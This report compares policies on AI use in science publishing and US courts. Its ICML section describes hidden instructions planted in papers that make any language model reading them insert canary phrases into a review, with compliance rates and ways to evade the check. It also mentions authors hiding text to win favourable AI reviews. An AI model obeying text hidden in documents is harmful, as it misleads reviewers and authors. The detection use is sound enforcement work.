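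Thorp based the ban on a view of what a scientific paper is. He argued that machines are tools for the people who pose the hypotheses and make sense of the results, so a paper has to come from a human mind and be expressed by one. On this view, AI text is wrong whatever its quality. But that same week Springer Nature and Elsevier, which together publish nearly 6,000 journals, told authors they could use ChatGPT if they disclosed it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Of the policies compared in Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, only the one at *Science* forbade AI-generated content.

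The ban lasted less than ten months. On 16 November, Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported the terms that replaced it. Authors could use AI in their research or writing if they disclosed it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. They were responsible for accuracy and for avoiding plagiarism, and editors could decline a manuscript if its authors had used AI "inappropriately".

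Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, explained that they had started out very restrictive because they thought it prudent to wait until it was clearer which uses scientists would accept. By November several editors' organisations, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, had changed their own policies. These reasons concern what scientists find acceptable, so the reversal is little evidence of whether *Science* could have caught offenders. It does show that a ban can be useful as a temporary measure. But the editors could learn what authors would do with permission mainly because other publishers had already given it.

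The present policy distinguishes between more types of use. Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy*, a vendor's guide for authors, lists drafting, translation and editing data visualisations as uses to declare in the acknowledgements. Authors declare uses in the research itself in the methods section. Literature searches and "language refinement" need no declaration, so authors have to decide whether a use counts as refinement or drafting.

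The journals still bar authors from using AI to generate, refine or edit a picture that only illustrates the paper, unless the editors agree. In 2023 they said they would judge exceptions case by case, for instance for papers about AI itself, and that the policy might change as copyright law developed. Requiring permission suits images better than it would suit text, because few papers need an AI-generated picture, so few authors will apply.

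### How many authors disclose

Most large publishers now take roughly the position that *Science* moved to. Some began with bans and others with case-by-case permission, but a guide from the MIT Communication Lab (2023, updated November 2026) describes disclosure as the shared position.

The largest test of these policies suggests that they have changed little. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the policies of 5,114 journals and estimates from word patterns how much AI text appeared in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy, which nearly always required authors to disclose AI use. AI text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

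Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu searched, only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. But in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed such signs.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu's analysis does not establish that the policies caused the rise, though He and Bu think the policies may be moving some researchers toward openness. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of journals had one. That is close to what one would expect if the policies made no difference, assuming journals with and without a policy publish similar numbers of papers.

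The gap probably overstates how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu could not distinguish papers that a model had polished from papers it had drafted, and some journals do not require authors to declare polishing. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but a few journals collect them through cover letters or submission forms. They also did not have the date of each policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample. Only 27 of the journals banned AI outright, and He and Bu grouped these with the thousands that required disclosure, so their result is almost no evidence of whether a journal's ban reduces AI use.

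Even so, a gap of 40 to 1 is hard to explain by polishing alone. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of 816 researchers had used AI in their work. The paper adds that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, but authors find the statements hard to write and worry about how their AI use will look. He and Bu suggest that authors may leave AI use undisclosed partly because they fear harsher reviews.

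### ICML lets reviewers choose a ban

Peer review provides a better test of a ban, because one large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), enforced its ban in 2026 and published the numbers. ICML works much like a journal. Researchers submit full papers for other researchers to review, and must nominate one author of each paper as a reviewer.

ICML offered reviewers two policies. Policy A prohibited any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but they could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review.

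The ICML 2026 organisers surveyed past reviewers and concluded that any single policy would alienate a large group. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred Policy A as reviewers and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. About half would insist on Policy A for their own papers. Only 74 of 500 people answered, so these shares are rough.

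Authors could require Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was acceptable. This should have made reviewers more likely to obey, and obedience had more effect than detection in the invented journal example. ICML was mostly holding reviewers to a rule they had agreed to follow, whereas a journal that bans AI for everyone has to enforce the ban against people who think it is a mistake.

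Policy B was harder to enforce, although it was less strict. Because it allowed reviewers to polish their text with a model, traces of AI in a review did not prove a violation. The organisers admitted that they could not realistically enforce some parts of the policy, such as the requirement to use only tools that keep submissions private.

### Hidden text in the papers

To enforce Policy A, ICML hid instructions in the papers telling any language model that read them to include two particular phrases in its review. If both phrases appeared in a review under Policy A, the organisers had strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to a model.

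*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique. Ordinary detectors compare a text with the way people usually write, so a reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot may be falsely accused every year. Rao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the phrase at random, independently of anything the reviewer does.

Suppose the organisers have a list of 1,000 phrases and secretly draw one for each paper. If a reviewer who works without AI happens to use three of the phrases, the chance that the secret one is among them is 3 in 1,000, whatever the reviewer's style. More generally, if an honest review contains *k* of the *W* phrases on the list, the chance of a false match is *k* / *W*.

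That would still be too high for a big conference, since 10,000 such reviews would produce about 30 false matches. ICML therefore drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. A review that happened to contain ten phrases from the list would contain 45 pairs, so its chance of a false match would be 45 in 14 billion. Across 40,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match would be about 0.0001.

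That example uses invented inputs, but ICML's own calculation gave the same figure. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, puts the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every match, because a reviewer who noticed the hidden text might quote it to complain about it.

The method misses many violations. A reviewer can find the hidden text and delete it, or read the model's answer and retype the points in new words. Some models also ignore the hidden instruction. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time, whereas Rao and colleagues had reported 98.6% for their best variant with older models. They also found that paraphrasing with another model rarely removed the mark, which remained in more than 94% of marked reviews. But public descriptions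 of ICML's method were available for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could easily get around it.

ICML nevertheless detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. These were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those under Policy B, so the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The count is also a minimum, as Agarwal and colleagues say the method may have caught only some of the most careless use, in which a reviewer gives the file to a model and pastes the answer into the form.

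A conference can enforce a ban on AI with almost no false accusations if it controls the document that people will feed to the model. A journal editor checking whether an author used AI doesn't control any such document. Teachers can hide text in an assignment, but this only catches students who paste in the whole assignment.

### Who paid for the violations

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author nominated as a reviewer on each one had broken Policy A. This affected 398 reviewers, some of whom were nominated on more than one paper. The other 108 violators were not nominated on any active submission, so this penalty did not apply to them. ICML deleted every review that broke the policy. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because they had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

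The rejections also penalised co-authors. A doctoral student could have a paper that took a year rejected from the conference because a senior colleague had pasted someone else's paper into a chatbot. The student had no good way to prevent this, since reviewing is confidential and co-authors are not supposed to supervise it. Rejecting the whole paper probably deters nominated reviewers more than deleting their review would, and it gives research groups a reason to nominate someone reliable. But two reviewers who did the same thing could cause very different amounts of harm to other people.

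Enforcement also hurt authors with no connection to the violations. After ICML deleted the reviews, the people handling the papers they covered might need to find new reviewers at short notice. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so that work was wasted.

Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who read a paper closely, wrote two pages of notes and had a model turn them into a review, with the paper's file attached, would get the same penalty as one who never read the paper and had a model write the review. The check would not catch a careless review written without a model.

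Whether that makes the ban over-inclusive depends on its purpose. If ICML only wanted good reviews, it punished some harmless conduct. But ICML also wanted to respect authors who did not want anyone to feed their unpublished work to a model, and for those authors any such use was a harm, however good the review. The ban fits that second purpose much better. The penalty is also easier to defend than it would be under a universal ban, because reviewers had agreed to the rule and had a permissive alternative.

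### ICLR starts with disclosure and ends up checking references

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, chose a disclosure duty for 2026. Authors and reviewers could use language models if they said so, and they were responsible for the result. In its policy, ICLR worked through several cases in advance. A substantial falsehood from a model would be the authors' violation, for example, and a reviewer who generated a review from scratch might also breach confidentiality. Authors who hid text in their papers to get favourable AI reviews would be attempting collusion. (ICML's organisers used much the same trick for the opposite purpose.)

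In November 2025 the detection company Pangram Labs announced that more than a fifth of ICLR's reviews looked entirely AI-generated. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), only 9% of the conference's papers were more than half AI-generated, and 61% were mostly or entirely human-written.

The estimated share of AI-generated reviews depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared a new detector with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR papers. Pangram's classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, while the new one classified 5% as AI-generated and most of the rest as human reviews refined by a model. Applied to all 76,139 ICLR reviews, those rates would produce roughly 18,000 accusations with Pangram's detector and 3,800 with the new one.

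Author complaints provide some independent support for Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) searched nearly 160,000 author comments and found 58 cases in which authors accused a reviewer of using AI to generate a review. Pangram's detector had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. Authors presumably complained about the most blatant cases, so this shows that the detector can identify obvious AI reviews but doesn't show how it labels borderline ones. The small number of complaints also suggests that enforcement based on complaints alone would catch very few violators.

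Counts of fully generated reviews miss a lot of lighter AI use. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that many reviewers probably make the scientific judgments themselves and have AI polish the wording. Researchers seem more willing to accept AI assistance than AI-written reviews. *When disclosure rules are not enough* discusses survey results in which more than 60% rejected letting AI write a first review report, but 57% accepted AI that assists a human reviewer.

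Unlike ICML, which punished AI use regardless of a review's quality, ICLR tolerated AI use and judged reviews on their quality. It ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, when both labelled a review entirely AI-generated. The area chairs considered this when judging whether the review was poor, but ICLR did not punish anyone on a detector result alone. Reviewers whom the area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

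In papers, ICLR looked for invented references, which were easier to establish. Its software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging a real paper because its title had been translated into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the program chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each affected paper, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference.

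In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports that it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) without review, for procedural and content violations of every kind. It gives no separate number for invented references but says they help explain why the rate was higher than in past years.

ICLR had also warned in November that it would reject papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. But it later said it had enforced its policies largely by flagging AI-generated reviews and finding nonexistent references. To prove that an author had failed to disclose AI use, ICLR would have had to prove the use itself, which is also what makes a ban hard to enforce. The disclosure rule remained in force, but ICLR policed authors mostly under a fault rule, by checking for nonexistent references.

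### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, built a penalty around that kind of fault in May 2026. It allows authors to use AI. Its code of conduct makes every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced, and that duty extends to plagiarised, biased or misleading material. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for one kind of breach, in a post that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a model's output, they lose access to arXiv for a year.

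Dietterich's examples of evidence were nonexistent references and remarks the model left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes or a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. A moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal.

On its own, the general duty would leave moderators to decide how careless each author had been and how much punishment that deserved. The penalty works as a fault rule within that duty. Moderators look for a defect that anyone can check, and the first consequence is the same for everybody. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, but a flag from the software is not itself an offence. Authors can draft with a model without penalty if they check everything. Subtler carelessness still breaches the duty, but it does not trigger the ban.

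Moderators still have to judge what counts as "incontrovertible" evidence. A reference to a paper that never existed is strong evidence, while a reference to a real paper with the wrong year and a garbled title could come from a model or a tired human. Under this standard, moderators must let doubtful cases go, which lowers the rate of false accusations but lets more offenders escape.

The punishment after the first year is also less fixed than first announced. Dietterich said that suspended authors would afterwards have to get papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Two months later Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this would apply "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically for three papers.

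All co-authors normally share the responsibility. This is easier to justify than ICML's penalty, because co-authors can read their own paper before one of them posts it. Shared responsibility works badly for physics collaborations with thousands of members, so arXiv would not suspend a whole collaboration. It would leave the collaboration to identify and punish the member who posted without clearance, and arXiv might also suspend that member. People fraudulently listed as authors without their knowledge have not consented to the paper, so they do not share the responsibility.

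### Policing thousands of papers

Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers. But she told Times Higher Education that science already has many rules and few ways of enforcing them (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Other scholars thought a one-year ban was too harsh for a first offence.

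A study by Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University said the study implied that thousands of papers with invented references are posted on arXiv every year. If arXiv pursues all of them, its staff have to decide each case and answer the appeals, but if it pursues only a few, authors have little reason to start checking their references.

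If 3,000 papers a year contain invented references and each takes an hour to confirm, the checking alone takes 3,000 hours, before any appeals. Each case takes less time to decide under a fault rule than under a general duty, but thousands of cases still require a lot of work.

Fabricated references are probably becoming more common. The Next Web describes a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many of these papers had passed peer review. The 2026 rate is still below 0.4%, far lower than most estimates of AI use, so a rule against fabricated references leaves nearly all AI-assisted authors unaffected.

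Little information on enforcement is public so far. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, says that arXiv banned a batch of authors in May over invented references, but gives no number, so it is hard to say whether Richardson's fear of token enforcement has come true. Submissions kept rising, from about 30,000 a month between March and July to more than 40,000 in September. The penalty may still have made authors check their references, but submission counts would not show that.

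### arXiv falls back on counting papers

arXiv has also tried rules that do not require anyone to look for AI. In the autumn of 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles that had not been through peer review, because so many seemed to be AI-written. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested the reasoning with two detection methods. AI text was indeed more common in review articles than in other papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and the estimated number of AI-generated ones among them was almost six times higher. The rule thus left most AI-generated papers untouched, while the field of computers and society stood to lose up to half of its papers. As a proxy for AI text, "review article" was both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

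On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv had previously left such limits to each moderator's discretion. It said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which delayed everyone else. Its nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, and a flat limit spares them from arguing with each prolific author.

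A limit on the number of submissions relies on an even rougher proxy than a rule based on article type. Avasthi (2026) objects that someone using AI tools and lab automation can now go from question to result in days, and that rejected submissions count toward the limit. Victor Galitski, of the University of Maryland, thinks the limit is too weak because co-authors can take turns submitting. Siddhesh Zādéy, of Columbia University, sees little harm in it because writing two preprints a month is a lot of work.

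In the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. One month is weak evidence, and the number might have been higher without the cap. But if most of the growth comes from authors who each submit one or two papers, a limit on prolific authors will not stop it.

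Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, argues that rejected papers move to other sites and that servers should instead improve verification, for instance by checking references and testing whether a paper's code runs. Her company would benefit from that, but ICLR's experience partly supports the idea, as long as people check what the software finds. Dietterich says arXiv is testing moderation methods based on language models but is still far from using them.

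## Courts: banning the tool or penalising the fault

American courts were dealing with invented sources three years before arXiv set its penalty for them. The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in a federal court in New York. In 2023 a lawyer for the plaintiff used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting brief (a written argument to the court) cited several decisions that did not exist. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, describes one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The citation led to a different case, and the brief named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as one of the judges who had supposedly decided *Varghese*.

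The court sanctioned the lawyers without needing a policy on AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires a lawyer, or a party without a lawyer, to sign every motion and similar paper. As Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) explain in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, the signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will, and that the filing isn't meant to harass anyone or cause delay. A judge can sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party for a violation.

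Despite its name, Rule 11 is mostly a standard, because a judge decides afterwards whether an inquiry was reasonable. When a filing cites invented cases, it works almost like a rule, because few judges would call it reasonable to cite a decision without checking that it exists.

### Four responses

Three days after the *New York Times* reported on *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI. A standing order is a judge's own instructions for every case in their court. By June 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges had issued 28 such orders, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

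A few judges chose bans. Yeary, who surveyed the orders for the Drug and Device Law blog, reports that Judge Newman in southern Ohio forbids any use of AI in preparing a filing, except for information from legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office software. A lawyer who breaks the ban risks a fine, a contempt finding, or having the filing struck or the lawsuit dismissed. Judge Boyko in northern Ohio has the same policy. The Western District of North Carolina requires every filing to come with a certificate stating that nobody used AI for the research, apart from AI built into traditional legal research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation.

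These exceptions permit ordinary software, but search engines and Word now include generative AI, so a lawyer could arguably use it in Judge Newman's court without breaking the ban. The bans also apply to different tasks. North Carolina's certificate covers research, while Judge Coleman in Chicago prohibits using AI to draft memoranda. A lawyer who finds cases with a chatbot but writes the memorandum without AI may have complied with Judge Coleman's ban, even if the chatbot made the cases up.

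Other judges require disclosure. Judge Baylson in Pennsylvania tells filers to disclose "that AI has been used in any way", which, read literally, includes using a spell-checker. Magistrate Judge Fuentes in Chicago requires disclosure only for generative AI, but filers must say which tool they used and how. Judge Vaden, of the Court of International Trade, requires filers to mark the passages written with AI and certify that no confidential business information leaked. In the Northern District of Texas, the disclosure must appear on the first page of the brief under its own heading.

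Verification duties are more common, and judges often combine them with disclosure. Judge Starr's order lets filers certify either that they will not use generative AI for drafting or that a person will check its text against "print reporters or traditional legal databases". Judge Cronan in New York wants a detailed description of the steps the filer took. Judge Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the District of Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing, whether or not anyone used AI.

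Judge Kacsmaryk in Texas also requires a certificate, but his reason would support a ban. He writes that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their biases and serve the law and their clients, while a program owes allegiance to nobody. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Yet he lets parties ask for permission if they believe a platform is accurate and reliable enough for legal briefing, so in practice permission seems to depend on accuracy.

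The fourth response is to rely on existing rules. The Illinois Supreme Court permits AI and has advised judges not to require disclosure, but the advice isn't binding and several Illinois judges do require it. The Texas Supreme Court was due to discuss a complete ban, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

### The Fifth Circuit declines to make a rule

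The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring filers to verify AI-generated text but rejected the idea. The rule it proposed in November 2023 would have made filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) reports that a material misrepresentation would have led to rejection of the document and sanctions.

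Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented on the proposed rule. Many said that lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information, while some wanted a stricter rule. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided against a special rule, and its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

The court had to act on that warning in *Fletcher*. The lawyer Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements, and in February 2026 the court fined her $2,500 under its existing powers. The judges could find the faults just by comparing the brief with the cases and the record, but finding out what had caused them took much longer. Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. The judges then searched the case summaries on several legal websites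 for the quotations and found none of them.

They needed the answer because Hersh's evasiveness was part of what they punished. A court enforcing a ban would have to settle the same question every time, and a correct brief would contain no fake quotations to start from. Unlike journal editors, judges can order a lawyer to answer questions and punish a false answer. But they need a reason to ask, usually a bad citation. A ban will therefore rarely catch lawyers who use AI well, and it mostly burdens the lawyers who obey it.

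Chief Judge Elrod, who wrote the *Fletcher* decision, said the problem was getting worse. Existing rules had not solved it, but neither had special rules elsewhere. The Eastern District of Texas already had a local rule on AI when it noted a growing number of filings with unchecked AI material. It responded by revising the rule, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

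### Two briefs under four policies

Suppose one lawyer has a model draft a brief, then reads every case it cites and corrects the mistakes, so the brief is accurate. Another lawyer uses no AI but cites a half-remembered decision without looking it up, and the decision turns out not to exist.

| Policy | Correct brief, drafted with AI | Fake citation, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on AI | Breach | No breach |
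| Duty to disclose AI use | No breach if the lawyer disclosed it | No breach |
| Duty to verify AI text | No breach once the lawyer certifies the check | No breach |
| Rule 11 alone | No breach | Breach, unless the judge finds the inquiry reasonable |

The ban penalises the accurate brief because its author used a model, and it misses the fake citation because the second lawyer didn't. The duties to disclose AI use and to verify AI text miss the fake citation for the same reason, and the disclosure duty also penalises the accurate brief if its author forgets to mention the model. Only Rule 11 gives the right result for both briefs, but it requires a judge to decide what was reasonable.

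Rule 11 applies in all these courtrooms, so the second lawyer could still be sanctioned whichever special order was in force. The table shows what each policy does by itself. North Carolina's certificate would cover his conduct even without Rule 11, because its second half applies to every citation, however the lawyer found it.

Invented citations were exceedingly rare before generative AI, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. A checking program they ran on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021 found more than ten citation errors, but the examples they give are slips, such as citing volume 216 of a law report instead of 276. So a policy that overlooks fake citations written without AI does little harm. Forbidding accurate briefs drafted with AI does much more, and that harm grows as more lawyers use the tools.

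### The argument over special orders

Grossman and colleagues think judges should not issue individual orders on AI. One of them, Grimm, is a retired federal judge, so the objection does not come only from people who have to comply. Their main argument is that the orders duplicate existing duties. Anyone who files a chatbot's citations unchecked breaks Rule 11, and professional conduct rules also require lawyers to be competent, to tell courts the truth and to protect clients' confidences. Requiring another certificate is unlikely to deter lawyers who disregard the risk of losing their licence.

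Grossman and colleagues also object that the orders are vague. Some may cover Grammarly, or a legal database that uses AI only to interpret searches and carries no risk of fake cases. Disclosure may also reveal how the lawyer prepared the case, which the law normally protects. Because each judge writes a separate order, a lawyer who practises in several courts has to keep track of them all. Grossman and colleagues would prefer public warnings or, failing that, a single rule for a whole court, adopted after public comment.

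A duty to verify AI text can have the same effect as a ban. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Grossman gives the example of a California judge who requires the lead trial lawyer to verify it personally, though in a large case the lead lawyer doesn't normally check the citations in every motion. The same judge advises lawyers to keep all their prompts. Grossman expects many firms to conclude that it is easier not to use AI.

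Judges who issued orders gave Law360 different reasons for them. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of California said lawyers kept pleading that they hadn't known AI could invent cases, so he uses his order to tell them. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania compared hers to an existing order requiring people without lawyers to disclose any help from a lawyer who isn't appearing in the case. She wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Yeary adds that opponents can use certificates by comparing what a lawyer certified with what the brief contains.

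Kang's reason was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that ignorance of the risk was certainly no longer an excuse. The argument that these orders duplicate existing rules also has a weakness, because an order that only repeats Rule 11 adds almost no work for a careful lawyer. Most of the burden comes from judges' additions, such as records of prompts, signatures from everyone involved and definitions of AI that nobody can apply with confidence.

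### People without lawyers

Bans are hardest on people who cannot afford a lawyer. A tenant facing a company in court may have only a chatbot for help, while the company can pay a lawyer to write its brief without AI. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University told Law360 that a ban takes a valuable resource away from people who cannot afford a lawyer and do not qualify for legal aid. He said it was unclear whether such bans cover AI tools that legal aid organisations offer.

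The tenant is also more likely to cite a fake case. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the citations they produced. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, now about a year old, did worse than those GPT-4o models and hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If these errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one.

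The tenant can verify citations only if she can look the cases up. Many American decisions are available only in paid databases such as Westlaw and Lexis, and Judge Starr's order lists traditional databases as one of two acceptable ways to check. In Canada, the free database CanLII includes most court decisions, so Liu and colleagues think Canadian courts can reasonably expect even people without lawyers to confirm that a case exists. Linna suggests that American judges use the courts' existing research tools to check citations filed by people without lawyers.

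But the opposing party in each case may have to pay a lawyer to discover that the tenant's authorities don't exist. In one Mississippi case, a court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. Grossman and colleagues accept some special treatment for people without lawyers. They see no problem with requiring these litigants to disclose AI help, though they oppose the same duty for lawyers.

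### Florida and the Tenth Circuit

Florida's supreme court amended Rule 2.515 on 28 May 2026 (Mills, *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*, 2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing, with or without a law degree, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Possible sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal and paying the other side's costs (National Law Review, *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue*, 2026). Filers do not have to say whether they used AI.

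This rule penalises the fault, and it gives the right result for both briefs. The accurate brief complies, and the brief citing an imaginary decision breaches the rule whatever tool its author used. Judges must still decide whether a real case with a wrong page number is "accurately cited", and they can choose among the sanctions.

Florida's supreme court mainly wanted to clear up local confusion. Several of the state's trial courts had issued their own orders on AI. The supreme court called these reasonable but said they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations", according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026). It also wanted to remove any doubt that judges could punish false citations. The court agreed with Grossman and colleagues about inconsistent orders, but did not accept that existing duties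 were enough.

The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, is the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on the use of AI in court filings. It approved the rule on 20 November 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027. According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, filers may use AI but must certify that a human has checked that every authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate and that the decisions support the arguments.

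The duty to check that decisions support the arguments goes beyond the plain wording of Florida's rule. It also calls for more judgment, since lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision supports. The Tenth Circuit adopted a verification duty, but it will presumably learn of most breaches from defects in filings. Accounts differ on whether the certificate covers all filings. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes a requirement for filings that use AI. If the certificate covers only those filings, the lawyer who cited a decision from memory would again have nothing to certify, and the court would have to punish him under its general rules.

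The court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, start disciplinary proceedings and make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees. It may sanction the lawyer, the client or both. A client could therefore lose an appeal because of a lawyer's carelessness, much as co-authors at ICML lost papers because of a colleague's review. Treating one argument as waived is a narrower penalty, since the client loses only the point that rested on the bad citation.

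The Tenth Circuit could already punish misuse of AI before it proposed a rule on it. In December 2025 it ruled against an appellant named Moore and, in the alternative, dismissed his appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. When the proposal came out in September, the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, said the court still wanted a rule because it kept seeing AI material that nobody had checked, even though lawyers already had to check their filings (InternetUA, *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи*, 2026). Only a few people commented on the proposal.

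Rules that require checking also differ on who must do it. In July 2026 a California appeals court fined a lawyer named Floyd $1,500 over invented quotations. He had added AI-supplied passages to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports the court's view that this plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because lawyers must read the cases they cite. North Carolina's certificate allows a paralegal to do the check. Under California's stricter duty, Floyd would have been at fault even if the brief had contained no errors, although the court would probably never have found out.

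### What Charlotin's database shows

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-invented material. He started it in 2025 and collects cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it held 2,334 cases worldwide in late November and covered the United States best.

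Charlotin's quarterly case count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a 19% drop overall. He had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter with more than five weeks left. That is about half the third quarter's daily rate, though he may not yet have found all the recent decisions. Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse in February, during the quarter with the most cases so far this year.

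Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and also to greater awareness of the problem. This is plausible for lawyers who pay for legal research software, but it fits less well with Liu and colleagues' results for free models, unless free models have improved since GPT-5.1. The decline may also reflect errors becoming harder to spot. Elrod notes that they are now often false quotations from real cases, which a busy judge is more likely to miss than a case that doesn't exist. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

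His database can't show which policy worked. It counts decisions in which a court identified a hallucination, and courts with strict policies may look harder. Suppose one court bans AI, checks every brief and finds 12 fake citations, while another relies on Rule 11, checks one brief in ten and finds 4. The second court found fewer fake citations, but if the briefs it checked were typical, it received about 40. Comparing courts also requires knowing how many filings each court received and how many of those involved AI.

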